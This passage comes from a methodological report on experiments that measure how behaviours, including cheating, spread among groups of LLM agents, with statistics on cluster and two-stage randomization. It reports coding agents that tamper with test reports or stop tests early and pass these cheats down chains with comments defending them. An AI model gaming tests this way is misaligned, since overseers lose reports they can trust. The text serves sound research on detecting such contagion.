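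A slope of 1 and an offset of 0, which Yang treats as averaging, would also result if agents ignored each other and kept their assigned opinions, so the experimenter also has to check whether opinions within each group moved closer together. The offset can also mislead because it is zero whenever the starting opinions average *p*, even if the shared leaning alone determines the final opinions.

The slope can also be low when agents strongly influence each other. If the shared leaning has a weight of 0.1 and agents ignore their neighbours, κ is 0.1 and the slope is 0.9. If the leaning keeps that weight but neighbours have a weight of 0.8, κ rises to 0.1 / 0.2 = 0.5 and the slope falls to 0.5. The slope falls because the leaning now affects each agent both directly and through neighbours that have already moved towards it.

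A straight line can also hide a tipping point. The population with β = 1.5 and *h* = 0.1 ends at *m* = −0.75 if it starts at −0.8, and at 0.91 if it starts at 0.8. A line through these two results has a slope of 1.04, which looks like near-perfect averaging, but a start at −0.2 would also have ended at 0.91. The experimenter should use many starting points and plot the outcomes before fitting a line.

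Yang also measured influence directly by changing one neighbour's stated opinion and recording how far the agent's answer moved. For each point that the neighbour's opinion changed, Claude's answer moved 0.15 points and DeepSeek's moved 0.43. In a control, a number that did not come from any agent had almost the same effect as a neighbour's opinion. The agents therefore seem to treat the number as evidence, whether or not another agent supplied it.

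Other researchers estimate the leaning by fitting models to conversations. Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, simulated networks of 30 agents that argued about climate change, vaccines and gun control. Adding a pull shared by all agents towards one opinion to the fitted models cut the error in the predicted average opinion by up to 88%. Models with this pull but no social influence often predicted as well as any other. *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models* (2025) also found, in discussions between agents, that a leaning on the topic had the largest effect in most models, followed by interaction.

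These fits do not rule out influence between agents. Once most agents have moved towards the shared leaning, an agent's neighbours pull it the same way, so the leaning alone can account for the whole movement in a fitted model. Probine and colleagues also caution that their shared pull may include effects of the prompt and of the software that scored the posts. The ratio of neighbour influence to the shared pull depended on the topic as well as the language model. For Gemma 3, it was 0.08 on vaccines and 2.39 on gun control.

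### Chains that outlast their source

A shared leaning can also make a behaviour appear to pass down a chain of agents. If each agent would cheat anyway, cheating will continue along the chain without any copying. Hu and colleagues extended their copying experiment to chains of six agents. Only the first agent read programs by the trained source, and each later agent read the previous agent's programs that had passed the weak tests. A shared leaning is unlikely to explain cheating in the Gemini chains, since the Gemini models did not cheat after reading only honest programs.

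They then worked out when a small share of cheats should grow. Let *k* be the number of programs that each agent reads and *x* the share of them that are cheats. Let θ₁ be the chance that an agent produces a successful cheat after reading exactly one, and *u*₀ the chance that it passes without cheating after reading none. When cheats are rare, an agent sees one with probability of about *kx*, so it produces a new one with probability *kx*θ₁. Almost all the other passing programs are honest, and an agent produces one of these with probability *u*₀. The share of cheats among the programs that the next agent can read is therefore about

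*k*θ₁*x* / *u*₀ = *Rx*, where *R* = *k*θ₁ / *u*₀.

A small share of cheats grows if this propagation factor *R* is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1. Suppose each agent reads five programs and, when one of them is a cheat, copies it 10% of the time. On hard tasks that agents solve honestly 40% of the time, *R* is (5 × 0.1) / 0.4 = 1.25, so cheating spreads. On easier tasks that they solve honestly 80% of the time, *R* is 0.63, and cheating dies out because honest programs crowd out the cheats.

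The chains broadly behaved this way. On the full set of tasks, honest programs generally diluted the cheats. Hu and colleagues then used only hard tasks, which an unexposed agent of the same model solved in at most half of its attempts. When the source tampered with the test reports, cheating stayed common in chains of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 after the source left, and continued at falling rates in several others. When the source stopped the tests early, cheating persisted among Claude Opus 5 agents and grew substantially among Gemini 3.1 Pro agents.

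For Gemini 3.1 Pro on hard tasks, the estimate of *R* was 3.40 (95% confidence interval 1.44 to 6.34) when the cheat came with comments defending it, and below 1 when it did not. The comments became more common and more persuasive along the chain, and the share of cheats rose sharply between the second and third agents. Testing only the source's original programs would have missed this, because later agents had changed what they passed on.

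Hu and colleagues also added honest programs to the pool in the Gemini 3.1 Pro chains. They predicted from separate measurements of θ₁ and *u*₀ that cheating would stop growing once these additions made up about 53% of the candidate programs. Cheating grew when they added none and persisted at 36%. It declined at 53% and 69%, and at 69% all three chains had stopped passing on cheats by the third agent.

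The theorem assumes that agents respond the same way throughout the chain, and it applies only when cheats are rare. Even if *R* is below 1, cheating can persist in a chain that starts with many cheats, because an agent may be persuaded by several examples but not by one. Cheating can also die out by chance when *R* is above 1. If an agent makes 100 independent attempts, each with a 2% chance of producing a cheat, the probability that it passes on no cheats is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%.

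### When small tests mispredict large groups

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, tested how far results from single agents and small groups carry over to larger ones. Pairs of agents repeatedly chose one of two words, gaining points if they matched and losing points otherwise. Each agent remembered its last five rounds. The researchers compared an agent's first choice, made before it had interacted with any other agent, with the word the whole group eventually settled on.

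Groups sometimes amplified the preference that agents had individually, but they could also reverse it or create one where none existed. When choosing between "straight" and "gay", individual Llama agents preferred "straight", while groups of six or more favoured "gay". GPT-4o agents had no initial preference between "White" and "African", but groups of 3 settled on "African" in 60% of runs, groups of 10 in 72%, groups of 100 in 98% and groups of 1,000 in practically all. A pilot with groups of 3 would have shown a result fairly close to chance.

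A few lucky early matches can decide the outcome in a small group, but in a large group luck matters less and the outcome depends on how agents respond to their experience. The size at which the outcome became fully predictable ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. Only groups above that size followed the equations that Flint and colleagues derived for an infinite population.

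The researchers simulated their large groups using data from single agents. An agent that remembers up to five rounds can have 1,365 different memories, and they measured its choice probabilities for every one. Simulations using these probabilities closely matched groups of live models. An experimenter can therefore predict a group's behaviour from single agents if the tests cover every situation the group will create, but an agent's first choice covers only one of those situations.

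The number of peers an agent sees is also part of its situation. De Marzo and colleagues found that as the list grew from 20 agents to 500, conformity held steady or rose, and the leaning tended to weaken. Yang found that ranking models by their response to a single neighbour could give the wrong order for how much their groups converge. DeepSeek moved the most towards one neighbour's number but hardly moved towards a group that argued in words, and its groups of six stayed divided. Claude moved the least towards one neighbour, yet its groups converged. A model's response to a group's written arguments predicted the final spread of opinions better, with a correlation of −0.70 across 16 models.

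Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, show that a prediction can be wrong if it leaves out how many accounts an agent follows. Their agents decided whether to share a political post after learning how many of the accounts they followed had shared it. An agent almost never shared a post when 2 of the 10 accounts it followed had shared it, but when 20 of 100 had, the chance was between 20% and 94%, depending on the post.

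Baumann and Starnini then simulated networks of 1,000 agents. Curves measured separately for each number of contacts closely predicted how far a post would spread. When they averaged the curves over all numbers of contacts, the predictions for networks with a few highly connected agents were off by an average of 17 to 38% of the population. A curve from one large group also failed, predicting that almost any post would take off if treated as a response to the share of contacts, and hardly any spread if treated as a response to their number.

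Who meets whom can matter even when the number of contacts stays the same. Flint and colleagues found that large groups of Llama agents choosing between "young" and "old" often failed to agree. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) reports that some networks with lasting neighbours restored agreement. When the researchers kept each agent's number of neighbours fixed but let the neighbours change, none of the 300 runs in any condition reached agreement. A test that reshuffles agents could therefore give the wrong answer for a company whose agents always work with the same colleagues.

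## Giving whole groups separate or shared stores

An experimenter can test how a shared store affects live groups by randomly giving one to some groups and not others. Agents in a group with a live store can read, copy and build on each other's notes as they would in ordinary work. The experimenter then compares the average behaviour of the groups. Statisticians call this design cluster randomization. *Cluster‐randomized controlled trials* (Chaplin and Dwan, 2023) gives schools, communities and clinics as examples of groups that researchers assign to a treatment as a whole.

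The company with 800 coding agents could divide its 40 groups among three kinds of store. These figures are invented:

| Store | Groups | Average share of agents that use the trick |
|---|---|---|
| One live file shared by the group | 14 | 20% |
| A private file for each agent | 13 | 7% |
| A fixed file of harmless notes | 13 | 5% |

With the private-file control, an agent can still write notes and reread them, but it has less to read than an agent with a shared file. The fixed-file control can match the length of a live file, but it takes away the agent's own notes. The two controls give similar results here, so these differences probably matter little, and sharing raises the use of the trick by about 13 to 15 points.

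This difference is the total effect of sharing, including feedback from agents that copy the trick and then write about it. Leakage of a treatment from one person to another is a nuisance in most medical trials, but *Key considerations for designing, conducting and analysing a cluster randomized trial* (2023) notes that in vaccine trials it can be part of what researchers want to measure, which is a good reason to randomize whole groups.

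The group averages don't show which agent influenced which, or which note mattered. The average would be the same whether one note persuaded three readers or three agents in a chain each persuaded the next. The experiments with planted notes are better suited to those questions.

### Stores that look the same but are not shared

Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, built groups of four agents in which two agents each held half of a calculation. Neither could work out the other's half, so both could submit the right answer only if they exchanged results. Each agent had a store described as part of its own workspace, and no prompt mentioned other agents. The store was shared in some groups and private in others, but the instructions and commands were identical.

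The researchers also varied one clause in the prompt, which told agents to "check your workspace again before submitting". Two members of the team wrote separate versions of the software, and each ran 50 groups per condition. The table gives the number of groups in which both agents found the answer, for the model gpt-6-astra:

| | Private store | Shared store |
|---|---|---|
| Without the clause | 0 and 0 of 50 | 1 and 0 of 50 |
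| With the clause | 0 and 0 of 50 | 49 and 47 of 50 |

The zeros in the private column are expected, because those agents could only have guessed. They also help check that no hidden route connected the agents. With the clause, agents in both kinds of group wrote down their results equally often, so the private store kept agents from sharing results without stopping them from writing.

The top row shows that an experiment could easily miss the effect of a shared store. The agents all looked at the store in their first step, when it was empty, and their partners typically wrote to it one step later. Without the clause, no agent listed the store's contents again after its partner had written. A company that starts all its agents at once with an empty file might see no effect of sharing for the same reason, even if agents that arrived later would copy from the file.

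Claude Sonnet 5 almost never succeeded, even with a shared store and the clause, because its agents rarely wrote anything down. When Abrahamsson and colleagues put the missing values in the store beforehand, its agents succeeded in 48 and 50 of 50 groups. If a group experiment finds no effect, the company should therefore check the logs for whether agents wrote to the store and whether others looked at it afterwards.

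The researchers ran the conditions one after another, so a change in the provider's model between conditions could explain a small difference, though it is unlikely to explain a drop from 49 groups to none. Running the conditions at the same time avoids this problem.

### Replaying the same history

Averaging across groups can also hide influence. If one group's notes happen to favour the trick and another's happen to warn against it, sharing pushes the groups in opposite directions and the average may not change. To detect this, the experimenter can run many identical groups and measure how much their results vary.

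*Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) developed this design to study hit songs. The Music Lab website offered 48 songs by unknown bands to 14,341 people. It randomly assigned each visitor to an independent condition or to one of eight separate "worlds". Visitors in the independent condition saw only the songs, while those in a world also saw how often earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. All the worlds started with the same songs and no downloads, so they were repeated runs of the same process.

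Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, repeated the experiment with agents. They tested 13 models, from Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5, and created 17 worlds for each:

| Display | Worlds per model | Agents per world | What agents saw |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1,440 | Titles in random order |
| Weak | 8 | 720 | Titles in random order, with the number of earlier recommendations |
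| Strong | 8 | 720 | The same numbers, with the most recommended titles first |

This makes 12,960 agents per model and 168,480 in all. Each agent had a persona with an age, a gender, a country and favourite kinds of music. It chose four of 48 newly generated songs by title, read their lyrics, and decided which to recommend. In the weak and strong conditions, its recommendations raised the counts that the next agent saw. The agents exchanged no messages, so earlier choices could influence later agents only through the counts and the order of the list.

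### Divergence and unpredictability

Hashemi and colleagues used two main measures, both based on a song's share of all the recommendations in its world. Let *p*(*i*) be the share of song *i* in a world that displays counts, and *q*(*i*) its share in the independent world. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two worlds is

*D* = Σᵢ *p*(*i*) ln[*p*(*i*) / *q*(*i*)].

It is zero if the shares are identical and grows the more they differ. The researchers added half a recommendation to every song's count to avoid dividing by zero.

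Salganik and colleagues introduced a measure called unpredictability, which compares the eight worlds with each other and leaves out the independent world. For each song, it averages the absolute difference in share between two worlds over all 28 pairs. The average over all songs is the unpredictability *U*.

A market with two songs, each with half the recommendations in the independent world, shows how the two measures can disagree:

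| Share of the first song in the eight worlds | Divergence | Unpredictability |
|---|---|---|
| 90% in all eight | 0.37 | 0 |
| 90% in four and 10% in four | 0.37 | 0.46 |

The pattern in the upper row can arise without feedback. Seeing recommendation counts might make every agent favour songs that sound popular, which would move all the worlds the same way. But low unpredictability doesn't rule out feedback, because if the agents share a strong leaning, every world can reach the same outcome even with feedback.

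The lower row is hard to explain without feedback. The worlds had the same model, songs and instructions, so a common cause should have affected them all in the same way. When agents choose independently, different songs get ahead by chance in different worlds, but these differences mostly average out over hundreds of agents. If agents follow the counts instead, songs that happen to get a few early recommendations attract more, and the worlds' results diverge.

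Chance alone still produces some variation, so the experimenter needs a baseline. For this reason, the independent world in *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets* (Salganik and Watts, 2009) has twice as many members as the others. The researchers split it at random into two halves, each the size of an ordinary world, and measure how much the halves differ, then average this difference over 1,000 random splits.

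The halves come from one world, so this baseline leaves out anything that might differ between separately run worlds, such as a model update. Several independent worlds would give a stricter baseline.

The company can use its groups with private files as this stricter baseline. Say that 10% of agents use the trick in both conditions, or two per group on average. With private files, the number per group has a standard deviation of about 1.3, as expected if agents decide separately. With shared files, 15 of 20 groups have no cases and the other five have eight each, a standard deviation of about 3.5. This greater variation suggests that sharing matters a great deal, even though the averages are the same. If different task versions were responsible, the groups with private files should vary about as much, because the company assigned private and shared files at random.

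### Thirteen models choose songs

In Hashemi and colleagues' experiment, displaying the counts changed the recommendations of all 13 models and made every model's worlds more unpredictable. With the strong display, unpredictability averaged 0.0239, compared with 0.0028 for the split independent worlds. Two strong-display worlds with the same model shared only about 43% of their distribution of recommendations, compared with about 93% for two halves of an independent world.

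Sorting the songs by count increased both divergence and unpredictability in 12 of the 13 models. An agent that ignored the counts but preferred titles near the top of a list would also have boosted the leading songs. Most models showed little such preference when the order was random, though Gemma 3 4B and GPT-4o mini had a modest one. Position cannot explain the effect of the weak display, because each agent in that condition saw the titles in a new random order.

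The researchers also tested whether the first 30 agents in a world predicted what later agents would recommend. The table shows correlations between songs' shares under the strong display:

| Population | Whole world and independent world | First 30 and later members |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.32 | 0.88 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.12 | 1.00 |
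| People in Music Lab | 0.56 | 0.72 |

A high correlation in the last column does not by itself show influence, because the first 30 agents and the later ones may like the same songs. Shared taste could account for much of the correlation for GPT-5, but not for Gemma 3 4B, because the songs that Gemma's agents preferred independently were hardly more popular than the others. Gemma's later agents almost exactly reproduced the ranking that the first 30 happened to set.

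Models that reason before answering were less affected on average, as were models with higher scores on general benchmarks. Lowering the sampling temperature, which makes a model's answers less random, did not reduce the effects. Letting agents read 12 songs instead of four reduced average divergence from 1.19 to 0.75. Some of the influence seems to come from the limit on reading, since a song that no agent opens cannot gain recommendations.

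The agents' average divergence was about nine times the human figure with the weak display and four times with the strong one. People also corrected themselves better. In 15 of the 16 human worlds, the second half of the downloads matched the independent ranking more closely than the first half did. Among agents, the match sometimes improved and sometimes worsened, and the average change was close to zero with the strong display.

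These comparisons with people are rough. People listened to recordings and downloaded songs, while agents read lyrics and recommended songs. The songs were different, and people could sample as many as they liked. In the first Music Lab experiment, people saw a grid instead of a list. People strongly preferred songs near the top of a list even when the order was random, so the sorted list may exaggerate how much they followed the counts. Hashemi and colleagues say that attributing the differences to the agents themselves would require a matched experiment with people.

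Agents also concentrated on the same songs more than people did in the independent worlds, where no one saw anyone else's choices. The Gini coefficient measures how unevenly recommendations are spread, from 0 if all songs get the same number to nearly 1 if one song gets them all. In these worlds it averaged 0.45 for agents and was 0.19 for people, so each model needs its own independent baseline.

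### Talking to others or writing alone

Agents in a group with a live channel have contact with each other, but they also produce more text than agents in an isolated group, and that text becomes part of their own context. Zheng and colleagues, whose work the first section introduced, added a condition to separate the effect of contact from the effect of the extra text.

Each set of eight identical agents had to divide a budget, either for community grants or for workers affected by automation. Half of the agents in each set received a private brief that favoured one view, and the other half received one that favoured another. In the talking condition, agents held six-turn conversations in pairs for 30 rounds, only with partners who had the same brief. In the brief-only condition, agents received the same briefs but had no conversations. In the solo condition, each agent reasoned privately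 about the budget for 30 rounds, with the same number of model calls as in the talking condition, and was told not to address or imagine another person.

Before and after, agents answered a ten-item personality questionnaire that had nothing to do with budgets. The researchers added up the absolute changes in an agent's scores on five traits and called the sum its drift. These are the differences in average drift for the main model, Qwen3-122B, with 95% intervals:

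| Comparison | Community grants | Workers and automation |
|---|---|---|
| Talking minus brief only | 0.92 (0.62 to 1.21) | 0.91 (0.58 to 1.26) |
| Solo writing minus brief only | 0.69 (0.36 to 1.01) | 0.71 (0.51 to 0.93) |
| Talking minus solo writing | 0.23 (−0.03 to 0.48) | 0.20 (−0.10 to 0.51) |

The first row shows that 30 rounds of conversation changed how agents answered, but solo writing produced about three quarters of the same effect, so the change can't simply be attributed to their partners. The additional effect of having partners was not statistically significant in either scenario. It could be zero, or it could account for about half of the total.

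Drift also measures how far an agent moved, not whether it moved towards its partners. Even agents given only a brief had an average drift of more than 0.7, because random sampling made their answers to the same questions vary. When Zheng and colleagues asked again without random sampling, those agents did not drift, but the talking agents still did.

The wording of agents' stated beliefs gives better evidence that they influenced each other. Over the 30 rounds, agents that talked to each other came to use more similar words than agents in different halves of the set. In the solo condition, the similarity between agents' wording stayed flat or declined. Some of the similarity among agents that talked is probably just vocabulary picked up in conversation, but that vocabulary also had to pass between agents.

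The effect of talking on drift varied between models. With GPT-4.1-mini, talking added 0.11 in one scenario and nothing measurable in the other. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, it added 1.6 and 1.3. The solo condition used only the main model, so it is unclear how much of these differences came from having partners.

For the coding agents, a private notes file can serve as the equivalent of solo writing. Comparing shared files with private ones removes the effect of rereading one's own notes, provided that agents write about as much in both conditions. Comparing shared files with no files would mix that effect with the effect of reading other agents' notes. Separating the two matters for cheating too, since most of Vaid's agents also copied a cheat labelled as their own.

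Neither Hashemi and colleagues nor Zheng and colleagues measured harmful behaviour. Recommending a popular song or changing answers to a questionnaire breaks no rule. A model that follows song counts might still refuse to copy another agent's cheating, so the company would have to repeat these designs with the behaviour it is worried about.

### One population counts once

Zheng and colleagues count each interacting population as one observation. The same rule applies to all these designs, because a chance event early in a run can affect every agent in it. Salganik and Watts likewise treat each group of several hundred people as the unit of analysis.

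Suppose the company merges its 40 groups into two groups of 400 agents, gives one group a shared file and the other private files, and finds that 40% of the first group and 2.5% of the second use the trick. The difference is large, but the company has observed only one group that shares a file. If the trick takes hold in only half of such groups, the company could just as easily have found almost no cases in the shared group. Adding another 400 agents to the same group would not reveal that other outcome.

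By this rule, Hashemi and colleagues' experiment contains 208 interacting populations, eight for each combination of model and display. For each combination, they calculated the correlation with the independent world from 384 pairs of shares, one for each of 48 songs in each of eight worlds. They did not test the correlations for significance because songs in the same world are not independent. Similarly, *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) ran a simulated technology forum 30 times with different random seeds, because a single run cannot show how much chance affects the result.

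The rule applies even if the experimenter finds no correlation between agents. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, the drift scores of agents in the same run were no more alike when the agents had talked than when they had not, but the agents' wording did show dependence. Because one measure may miss dependence that another would detect, the experimenter should choose the unit of analysis based on who could influence whom.

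This means cluster randomization needs more agents. *Key considerations for designing, conducting and analysing a cluster randomized trial* recommends randomizing individuals wherever possible, because assigning whole groups requires more participants and increases the risk of bias. With a fixed number of agents, many small groups give more observations than a few large ones. But small groups may behave differently from large ones, as Flint and colleagues found, so the groups should be about as large as those the company uses.

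The groups also have to be separate from each other. If all 40 groups commit code to one repository, agents with private notes files can find the trick in code written by agents with shared files. This could raise the use of the trick in both conditions and make the effect of sharing look smaller. The 40 groups would no longer be independent observations, because all 800 agents would be one population.

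## Two-stage randomization within and between groups

Comparing shared stores with private ones measures the total effect of sharing. To measure the effect of one behaviour once it has entered a group, the company with 800 coding agents can keep every store shared and seed the behaviour in some of the agents in some of the groups. It randomizes twice, first to set each group's saturation (the share of its agents that are seeded) and then to choose which agents in the group to seed. Statisticians call this a two-stage or randomized saturation design.

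### Drawing groups, then agents

In the group draw, the company picks 20 of its 40 groups and gives them a saturation of 25%. The other 20 groups get no seeds and serve as pure controls. In the agent draw, it picks 5 of the 20 agents in each seeded group and adds the trick to their instructions. Every other agent, in either kind of group, gets harmless text of the same length in the same place. All 40 groups run at the same time.

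The company can still randomize separately within each version of the task. But as Basse and Feller point out, it can divide the group draw only by features that all members of a group share, because they must all get the same saturation.

Without the agent draw, the company would have to seed every agent in the chosen groups. An agent that used the trick might then have followed its own instructions or its colleagues' notes, and the company could not tell which. Without the group draw, the company would seed five agents in every group, leaving no unexposed agents for comparison. *Optimizing Randomized and Deterministic Saturation Designs under Interference* (2022) treats both experiments as special cases of the two-stage design. The first has saturations of 0 and 100% only, and the second has the same saturation in every group.

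Choosing the seeded agents at random also keeps the unseeded agents comparable to the agents in control groups. Suppose the company instead seeded the five agents that started work first in each seeded group. If early starters use the trick 3% of the time without any seeds, and later starters 7%, a control group averages 6%. The 15 unseeded agents in a seeded group would average 7% even if no agent influenced another, and the difference would look like a small spillover.

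Researchers have used this design in trials with people. *Maternal and child health intervention to promote behaviour change* describes a trial in Honduras that randomized villages to different dosages and then randomized households within them. In the Indian insurance trial that Jiang and colleagues analyse, researchers offered insurance to 90%, 70% or 50% of the households in a village. Every village received some offers, so the researchers could compare these saturations only with each other.

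No published experiment with language-model agents appears to have used the full design. Zheng and colleagues came close by comparing whole sets of agents with and without private briefs. But in their experiment, no agent without a brief talked to an agent with one, so they could not measure the spillover effect of a brief. *Spillover benefit of pre-exposure prophylaxis for HIV prevention* applied the full design to "agents" that were simulated people in an epidemic model.

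### Forty groups with and without seeds

Suppose the company's experiment gives these results:

| | Number of agents | Agents that use the trick | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeded agents | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| Unseeded agents in seeded groups | 300 | 54 | 18% |
| Agents in control groups | 400 | 24 | 6% |

Across the seeded groups, 114 of 400 agents (28.5%) use the trick. The four effects follow by subtraction. The last column of the next table gives the expected values if agents never influence each other and the seed affects only the agent that has it.

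| Effect | Calculation | Result | Expected without influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 60% − 18% | 42 points | 54 points |
| Spillover | 18% − 6% | 12 points | 0 points |
| Total | 60% − 6% | 54 points | 54 points |
| Overall | 28.5% − 6% | 22.5 points | 13.5 points |

The overall effect is also the weighted average 0.25 × 54 + 0.75 × 12 = 22.5 percentage points. Without influence, about 18 of the 300 unseeded agents in seeded groups would use the trick. Since 54 do, seeding led to about 36 extra cases among them.

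A common cause alone would be unlikely to produce this 12-point spillover. Suppose half of the 40 groups have a tempting version of the task, which makes 10% of unseeded agents use the trick, while the other version makes 2% do so. Random assignment would put about 10 tempting groups on each side, seeded and control, so unseeded agents would average about 6% on both. An unlucky draw could put 14 tempting groups on the seeded side and 6 on the control side, giving expected rates of 7.6% and 4.4%, a gap of 3.2 points. Even if all 20 tempting groups landed on the seeded side, the expected gap would be 8 points, well short of 12.

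The direct effect is a poor guide to spread because it shrinks as spread grows. If unseeded agents copied the trick until they used it as often as the seeded ones, the direct effect would be zero. Baird, Bohren and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal Design of Experiments in the Presence of Interference*, give deworming as an example in people. Treated people soon catch worms again from those around them, so they may end up hardly better off than untreated people in the same community, although treating everyone would work. A company that compared agents only within seeded groups could similarly conclude that seeding a contagious trick had little effect.

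### Averages, weights and a regression

To estimate the spillover effect, the company calculates the share of unseeded agents in each seeded group that use the trick, averages these 20 shares, and subtracts the average share in the 20 control groups. It estimates the other effects the same way. Jiang and colleagues prove that such estimates are unbiased, meaning their average over all possible draws equals the true effect.

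The standard error also requires the assumption that an agent's outcome depends on how many of its groupmates have seeds but not on which ones. This assumption is more plausible for identical fresh agents than for people. It would fail if one agent in each group maintained the notes file for the rest, since seeding that agent would matter more than seeding any other.

When groups differ in size, the company has to decide whether to give equal weight to each group or to each agent. Suppose half the groups on each side have 10 agents and half have 30, and every seeded group has five seeds. The spillover effect is 20 points in the small groups and 8 in the large ones. The average effect is 14 points if each group gets equal weight, and (10 × 20 + 30 × 8) / 40 = 11 points if each agent does.

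Pooling all the unseeded agents gives neither answer. A small seeded group has 5 unseeded agents and a large one has 25, so the pooled estimate is (5 × 20 + 25 × 8) / 30 = 10 points. This gives the small groups too little weight because half of their agents are seeded and drop out of the comparison. To correct this, the company can count each unseeded agent 10/5 = 2 times in a small group and 30/25 = 1.2 times in a large one, which restores the 11 points. It can also estimate the effect separately for each group size and combine the results. In Basse and Feller's simulations, pooling produced a bias about as large as the standard error when the effects varied with household size, while combining separate estimates removed almost all of the bias and gave the smallest standard errors. They recommend reporting both the group-weighted and the individual-weighted effects.

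An ordinary regression gives the same estimates. Let *H* be 1 for agents in seeded groups and 0 for the rest, and let *Z* be 1 for agents that have a seed themselves. The model is

*Y* = α + β₁*HZ* + β₂*H*(1 − *Z*) + error,

where *Y* is 1 if the agent uses the trick. In the example, the regression gives α = 6%, which is the control rate, β₁ = 54 points, the total effect, and β₂ = 12 points, the spillover effect. Basse and Feller prove the match for experiments with one treated member per group, and Jiang and colleagues extend it to several treated members and several saturations. If group sizes vary, a weight for each agent reproduces the group-weighted estimates. The weight is 1 divided by the number of groups at that saturation and by the number of agents in the group with the same seeding status.

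The regression also has to allow for agents in the same group resembling each other. Suppose the share of unseeded agents that use the trick has a standard deviation of 15 points across the seeded groups and 7 across the control groups. The standard error of the spillover effect is then √(15²/20 + 7²/20) = 3.7 points. A regression that treated the 700 unseeded agents as independent would give a standard error of about 2.5 points, making the result look more certain than it is. In Basse and Feller's simulations, 95% confidence intervals contained the true spillover effect only about 87% of the time when the analysis ignored the groups, and 98% of the time when it allowed for them.

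Basse and Feller applied these methods to the school letters in Philadelphia. The letters lowered the chance of chronic absence by about 4 percentage points for the child named in them and about 3 points for that child's siblings, each with a standard error of 1.5 points. Including the effect on siblings cut the estimated cost of an extra day at school from about $5 to about $3.

### How many agents to seed

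Baird and colleagues calculate which saturations give the most precise estimates. If the experimenter cares equally about the total and spillover effects and uses one positive saturation, the best choice is to treat half the members of each treated group and leave 41 to 50% of the groups as pure controls. This share is large because both effects are measured against the control groups. The exact share depends on the intracluster correlation, the fraction of the variation in outcomes that comes from differences between groups. For groups of 20 and a correlation of 0.1, their formula gives 47%, so the company's even split of its groups is close to the best.

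The number of seeds per group affects the precision of the spillover estimate only slightly. According to the formula, seeding 10 agents in each group instead of 5 would raise the standard error by about 5%, because fewer unseeded agents would remain to compare. If 10 seeds produced a spillover of 18 points instead of 12, the effect would still be much easier to detect. But an outbreak that starts by itself probably begins with one or two agents, and groups with 10 seeds may be a poor guide to how it would develop.

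An experiment with one positive saturation also cannot show the shape of the response. In the next table, two invented behaviours have the same spillover effect when five agents have seeds:

| Seeded agents in a group of 20 | One note is enough | Several notes are needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 points | 0 points |
| 1 | 10 points | 0 points |
| 5 | 12 points | 12 points |
| 10 | 13 points | 30 points |

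If one note is enough to spread the behaviour, the company has to catch the first case, but if several are needed, it can tolerate isolated cases as long as they stay rare. It can distinguish the two by including groups with a single seeded agent, because one seed has an effect only in the left-hand column. A company that tested only one seed per group would wrongly conclude that the behaviour in the right-hand column does not spread. The first accepted cheat had most of the effect in Vaid's planted records, which therefore resemble the left-hand column, although those records were frozen and could not build up as a live file does.

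Seeding only one agent in a group also helps separate the effect of an agent's own seed from spillover between seeded agents. When five agents have seeds, each also reads the notes of the other four, so part of the total effect may be spillover. If an agent with the only seed in its group uses the trick 50% of the time, roughly 44 points of the 54-point total effect come from an agent's own seed and the other 10 come from the other agents' seeds. Baird and colleagues describe a voter-mobilization experiment with a suitable range of saturations, in which equal numbers of groups had no households treated, one, half or all.

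The company should keep its pure controls even if it adds saturations. Baird and colleagues find that the best design for measuring how effects change between two saturations has no pure controls. For groups of ten with a within-group correlation of 0.1, it treats 13% of members in half the groups and 87% in the rest. But if one note is enough to spread a trick, unseeded agents would use the trick at nearly the same rate at both saturations, and this design could fail to detect the spread.

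The saturation also has to be calculated over every agent that uses the store, including those outside the experiment. Baird and colleagues mention a study that sampled every fourth household in a neighbourhood and offered treatment to 80% of them, so the true saturation was 20%. If a group of 20 agents shares a notes file with 60 agents outside the experiment, five seeds give a saturation of about 6% (5 of 80), not 25% (5 of 20).

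### What extra saturations cost

Each added saturation leaves fewer groups at each level. Baird and colleagues give standard errors for the spillover effect, in standard deviations of the outcome, for 100 groups of ten with a correlation of 0.1. The standard error is 0.097 with controls and one positive saturation. It rises to 0.109 for the average spillover with controls and two positive saturations, chosen to measure averages and slopes together, and to 0.120 with five equally spaced saturations from 0 to 100%. Since standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of groups, the design with five saturations would need about 50% more groups to match the simplest one. With the company's 40 groups, it may be practical to compare only controls, groups with one seed and groups with five seeds.

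These figures assume that outcomes vary equally at every saturation. *Robust Signal Maximization in Spillover Experiments* (2026) notes that earlier work on the best saturations for measuring slopes relied on groups of equal size and on strong restrictions on the errors. Contagion will probably make outcomes vary more among seeded groups than among controls, because a trick may catch on in some seeded groups and die out in others. With standard deviations of 15 and 7 points, as in the earlier example, 27 seeded groups and 13 controls would give a standard error of 3.5 points, compared with 3.7 with an even split. A small pilot can show whether the seeded groups vary this much more.

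The design also has a cost if it turns out that nothing spreads. Jiang and colleagues compare it with an experiment that ignores groups and randomizes the same number of agents across the whole population. If there is no spillover and the treatment has the same effect on everyone, the variance of the estimated treatment effect changes by the factor

(1 − *r*) × (Σ *qp*) × (Σ *q*/*p*),

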